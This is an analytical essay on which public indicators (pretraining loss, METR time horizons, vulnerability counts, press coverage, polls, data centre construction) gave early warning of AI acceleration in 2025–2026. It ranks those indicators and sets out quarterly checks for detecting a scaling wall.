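OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall sharply around February 2026, and the company could presumably see this as each run finished. Outsiders didn't see the numbers until November 22. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, AI labs usually treat such data as trade secrets.

By then, OpenAI had already published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, on September 8. gw guesses that the model that produced it was GPT-6.2 Astra or one built on the same base model. If so, an outsider learned about the low loss 75 days after learning what the model could do.

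Greg Brockman's remarks about Spud in the spring were a hint, but executives often praise their next model. Without a number, nobody could tell how far Spud departed from the trend.

The press reported the earlier stall in pretraining from leaks in November 2024, two years before OpenAI's own figures confirmed them. Journalists with sources inside a company can therefore also be a leading indicator, although readers could not check the leaks. Analysts who agreed on the facts still disagreed about the explanation. According to Understanding AI, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Claude 3.5 Opus had performed well and that Anthropic had kept it to help train a smaller model.

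Anthropic's acceleration became public in stages. Its report on Opus 5.5, released on September 22, estimated the acceleration to be at least 1.5, as Zvi points out. This gave attentive readers six weeks' warning before METR's report made news, but it came 11 months after the change.

Careful analysis also takes time. Epoch AI published its test for acceleration in April 2026, 19 months after o1-preview. The test compared curves by how well they predicted later results, so it needed many months of data from after the change. A forecaster who waits for that standard of proof will have little warning.

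### How revised data flatter an indicator

When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimates for o3 and GPT-5 changed, and so did the estimated pace of progress between them.

| | o3 | GPT-5 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures available in August 2025 | 94 minutes | 138 minutes | 6.7 months |
| Figures revised in January 2026 | 121 minutes | 214 minutes | 4.5 months |

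In August 2025, when commentators were complaining about GPT-5, METR's data showed progress at its ordinary pace. The rapid progress for that period appears only in the revised chart.

A chart can also plot measurements at dates before they were made. Transformer gives o1 a time horizon of 41 minutes as of Christmas 2024, but METR didn't introduce the measure until March 2025. The row for reasoning models in the table of leads therefore uses the scores OpenAI published in 2024, not METR's chart.

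The break in OpenAI's loss is also much clearer in hindsight. When Cotra and Denain, working with Tom Cunningham, identified it in November 2026, they had several months of figures from after the break. In 2025, GPT-4.5 had lowered the loss, but o3's base model returned almost to the old level. Someone inside OpenAI who saw the first low figure of 2026 could reasonably have suspected that it was another exception like GPT-4.5.

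To test an indicator fairly, a forecaster should use the figures as first published and keep a dated copy of them. Otherwise, later corrections will make old warnings look clearer than they were.

### False alarms

Share prices gave a false alarm in August 2024, when Nvidia's stock fell suddenly after its chief executive mentioned a minor production problem that the company had already solved. Advisor Perspectives described the fall as one of the year's silliest events in technology stocks and predicted that investors would keep overreacting to any sign of a peak.

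METR's 2025 trial, which found that AI coding tools slowed developers down, misled people for longer. The Indian Express reports that skeptics took the result as proof that AI coding was mostly hype. The trial tested tools from early 2025, but people were still citing it after much better ones had arrived.

METR began a new trial in August 2025. In February, METR (2026) reported that more developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If the developers who gain most from AI stay away, the trial will underestimate the gain. METR thought AI probably now sped developers up, but it considered its data unreliable, so the refusals may have been more informative than the measured effect.

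Curve fitting also produced a false alarm. Ge and colleagues announced in February 2026 that the inflection point in METR's data had already passed, but a new result exceeded their curve's ceiling within weeks.

### METR's search for faster discovery

METR's note *Q* (August 14, 2026) compared the pace of public discoveries before and after January 2026 to test whether AI had sped them up. It covered software security, mathematics and optimization (making programs and algorithms more efficient).

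The clearest change was in security. People reported nine vulnerabilities in the widely used program cURL in all of 2025 and 36 in 2026 by June 24, about eight times the previous rate. For OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, the count went from six in 2025 to 39 in 2026 by August 5, about 11 times the previous rate. One database recorded 45% more vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but the number that attackers had used rose only 10%. Attackers may need more time to use the new ones, or many of them may be of little use to attackers.

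METR judged that mathematics had probably accelerated, but found this hard to measure. Researchers submitted 743 combinatorics papers in July, compared with 377 in January. This increase came before the big results of the fall, but more papers need not mean more discoveries. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found in June that papers did not seem to contain more theorems, figures or tables than before, and that the number of papers was growing fastest in AI.

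For the Millennium Prize Problems, METR's verdict was "too sparse". OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution 25 days later.

METR was right that such a list can't give early warning. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 26 years, or 0.038 a year. If AI had made this ten times faster from January 2026, the expected number of solutions by mid-August, seven and a half months later, would have been 0.24, and the chance of seeing none would have been e^−0.24, or 79%. The lack of solutions was therefore only weak evidence against even a tenfold speedup.

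Extrapolating from the excitement also worked badly. The note quotes the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who expected about 99% of current questions to be solved by the end of 2026. By early December, djbinder had counted 32 of the 100 most discussed problems as solved in the previous six months.

None of the seven optimization series in METR's note showed a clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish, for example, kept gaining about 50 rating points a year. METR found this puzzling and suggested that AI companies might be keeping their discoveries private, in which case public records wouldn't show an acceleration. METR's later work at Anthropic makes that more plausible, because it found that progress there had sped up months before the note appeared.

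### Measuring public attention

All the coverage dates in the table of leads depend on individual articles, and finding an earlier article would shorten the lead. Three rows share a date from an opinion piece. If the change in coverage is instead dated to the New York Times's April feature on METR, which The Indian Express republished, the usable lead for coding agents doubles to more than three months.

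A proper study would choose a set of newspapers in advance and have readers classify every article about AI progress as describing a slowdown, steady progress or a speedup. It would date the change in coverage to the first month in which speedup articles outnumbered slowdown articles and continued to do so afterward. Without such a count, the best evidence is the judgment of people who follow the coverage. According to Transformer, the gap between AI progress and what got attention was wider in 2025 than ever before. A public television interview that year (Bennett and Cuevas, 2025) was still about whether AI was a bubble.

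Polls are more systematic, but they may not measure whether people think AI is improving quickly. In the poll that AI Digest used, the share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem rose from four in 1,000 to six in 1,000 during 2025, which could easily be chance. Someone can also think AI is improving quickly without considering it the country's biggest problem. A better poll question, repeated every quarter, would be whether AI is improving faster or slower than it was a year ago.

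### A ranking for outsiders

This ranking puts the indicators most useful to someone outside the companies first.

| Indicator | Lead over coverage | Noise | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons and hard benchmarks | 6 weeks to 17 months | High | Public, usually after weeks |
| Data center construction | About a year for OpenAI's loss, none for Anthropic's speedup | Moderate | Public, through permits and satellite images |
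| Experienced users' reports | About 6 weeks for coding agents | High | Immediate |
| Pretraining loss and scores of unreleased models | 9 to 13 months | Lower, but loss misses reinforcement learning | Only when companies publish |
| Revenue | Not clear from these episodes | Moderate | Quarterly at best |
| Counts of famous problems solved | None | Very high | Immediate |
| Share prices | None | Very high | Immediate |

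Time horizons rank first, although they were so noisy that Lee could not tell in April 2026 whether the apparent acceleration was real. Construction ranks second because Epoch AI's researchers used chip supplies to predict in October 2025, about a year before the loss figures came out, that OpenAI would return to larger pretraining runs. Pretraining loss and unreleased models' scores would rank near the top if companies published them promptly.

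Five episodes give very little support for ranking the indicators. Three of them end with the same change in coverage, so the five amount to about three independent cases. An indicator with an even chance of moving before the news would do so in all three cases 12.5% of the time by luck. AI also kept improving in every episode. There hasn't been a general wall, so nobody knows how these indicators would behave before one.

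### What to check each quarter

A forecaster can keep track of most of this with five readings.

- Capital-spending plans and the largest data centers due in the next two years. If money or electricity ran out, companies would cancel or postpone sites while their current models were still improving.
- The loss of new base models, where companies publish it. If pretraining stalled, OpenAI's loss would stay near its best published figure of 0.732 despite larger runs.
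- Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a general wall, new models from several companies would fall below the old trend on tests that still had room for higher scores.
- Success rates on real work, for the same types of task each time. If progress no longer carried over from benchmarks, these rates would level off while test scores rose. Use would probably level off too. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September.
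- Revenue, together with how busy the chips are. If customers saw no reason to pay for better models, revenue growth would slow and chips would sit idle. Slow growth with fully used chips would point to a shortage instead.

A deliberate pause could affect some indicators in the same way as a scaling wall. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Anthropic has also delayed a run, and Tech Trenches notes that the company's own documents are the only source for the dates.

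Suppose a quarter with no measurable progress is 80% likely if there is a wall and 20% likely if there isn't. Someone who starts with a 5% probability of a wall should raise it to 17% after one such quarter and, if the quarters are independent, to 46% after two. But if the leading companies have all paused, such a quarter is about as likely without a wall as with one, and the probability should stay at 5%.
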